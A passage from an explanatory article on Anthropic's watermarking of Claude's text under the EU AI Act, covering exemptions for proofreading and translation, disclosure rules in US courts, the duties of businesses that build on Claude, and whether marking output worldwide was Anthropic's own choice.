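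This argument is less convincing for proofreading, because the user's request normally states the task. Anthropic could use software to classify requests and switch off the watermark for simple corrections. People could abuse that by asking Claude to "proofread" rough notes into an essay, so the software would also have to compare the result with the original. That seems feasible, but it would add another system that could make mistakes.

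Extending the masking of repeated phrases to cover the user's prompt would be simpler, because the software would not have to guess what the user intended. Most of Claude's corrections would then be unmarked, while new paragraphs would still carry the watermark. Anthropic has not disclosed whether it already does this, though its statement that the watermark can "live in the handful of corrections" suggests that at least some corrections remain marked.

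Translation is also exempt, but Anthropic has a much better reason to mark it. If Claude's translations were unmarked, people could easily avoid the watermark on text that isn't exempt. They could have Claude write an essay in French and then translate it into English.

### What a mark on edited text means in court

In American courts, the consequences of a mark depend heavily on local rules. According to the law firm Holland & Hart, some judges require lawyers to disclose any help from AI in preparing a filing, others require them to certify that they have verified AI-generated material, and others rely on the general rules about what lawyers sign.

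Under the strictest of these rules, the lawyer had to disclose even that Claude had proofread a brief, so a watermark on a brief that Claude only proofread could be relevant. Where the lawyer has to certify that the citations are real, the watermark is almost useless, because it doesn't show whether anyone checked them.

Holland & Hart expect that a detection API could let courts, clerks and opposing lawyers test filings. That has not happened on any scale so far, because Anthropic does not offer its detector to opposing lawyers.

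### Businesses that build on Claude

A business that uses Claude still has to meet its own legal duties, even though the output is watermarked. Anthropic tells companies that put Claude in their own products to "independently assess what Article 50 requires" of them, and promises technical guidance. OpenAI also leaves its customers responsible for working out which obligations apply to them.

A business first has to establish its role under the Act. The Canadian company with customers in Munich sells a product under its own name, so it may be a provider with its own marking and detection duties. Claude supplies the watermark, but the company would also need to give people a way to detect it. This is presumably why Anthropic gives selected businesses access to its detector to check their own output.

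The company must also make sure its own software doesn't destroy the watermark, for instance by having another company's model translate Claude's letter.

A business that publishes text or images is more likely to be a deployer, and may have to add a visible label. In its answers to common questions about Article 50, the European Commission says that the deployer is the company, not the individual employee. The company is still the deployer if freelancers operate the system on its behalf and under its control.

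StoryChief, which makes software for planning and publishing marketing content, divides the work of marking with its customers. It takes responsibility for adding machine-readable information to the images and videos they generate with its tools. But it warns them that they must still add a visible label where the law requires one, even if the file has a Content Credential or an invisible watermark.

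A watermark doesn't create a duty to label a text that otherwise needs no label. A business outside the EU that sells only to local customers may have no duties under Article 50, but its Claude text will still carry the mark. If its clients pay for human writing and Claude has polished it, the contract matters more than the AI Act, and it would be wise for the business to tell them it used Claude before someone else checks for the mark.

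### How much of this was the EU's decision

Euronews gave its August report two headlines. In one, EU rules "force" Anthropic to expose AI writing worldwide. The other, *EU compliance, delivered globally* (2026), is more accurate because it leaves open who decided to comply worldwide.

The law caused Anthropic to start marking text. Anthropic probably would not have introduced a text watermark in 2026 without a legal duty, because fear of losing customers had held OpenAI back from doing so.

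The choice of a watermark follows less directly from the law. *EU AI Act* (2026), a comparison of the official texts by the law firm Orrick, shows that the Commission's guidelines list watermarks as one possible technique alongside metadata, logging and fingerprints, while the Code makes them mandatory for signatories. The Code is voluntary (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), so Anthropic could have declined to sign it and tried to comply with the Act by storing fingerprints of Claude's answers, which would not have affected Claude's choice of words. But Anthropic would then have had to keep a searchable record of what Claude writes for its customers, and many of them would probably have disliked that even more than a watermark.

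Neither the Act nor the Code requires Anthropic to mark an email written for someone in Texas or a text in which Claude only corrected a comma. Stanciuc sees the worldwide scope as another example of European rules shaping products far beyond Europe. Companies often apply EU rules everywhere because a separate European version would cost more than it saves. But OpenAI evidently thought a separate version of ChatGPT was worthwhile, so the cost can't be prohibitive for a company of that size. The worldwide scope is best understood as Anthropic's own decision, made under legal pressure and with little time before its next model.

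If the AI Office accepts OpenAI's regional watermark, Anthropic will find it harder to justify marking all users' output by arguing that no durable alternative exists. If the Office rejects it because too much text generated outside the EU is meant for readers inside it, other providers may have to mark their output worldwide, as Anthropic does.
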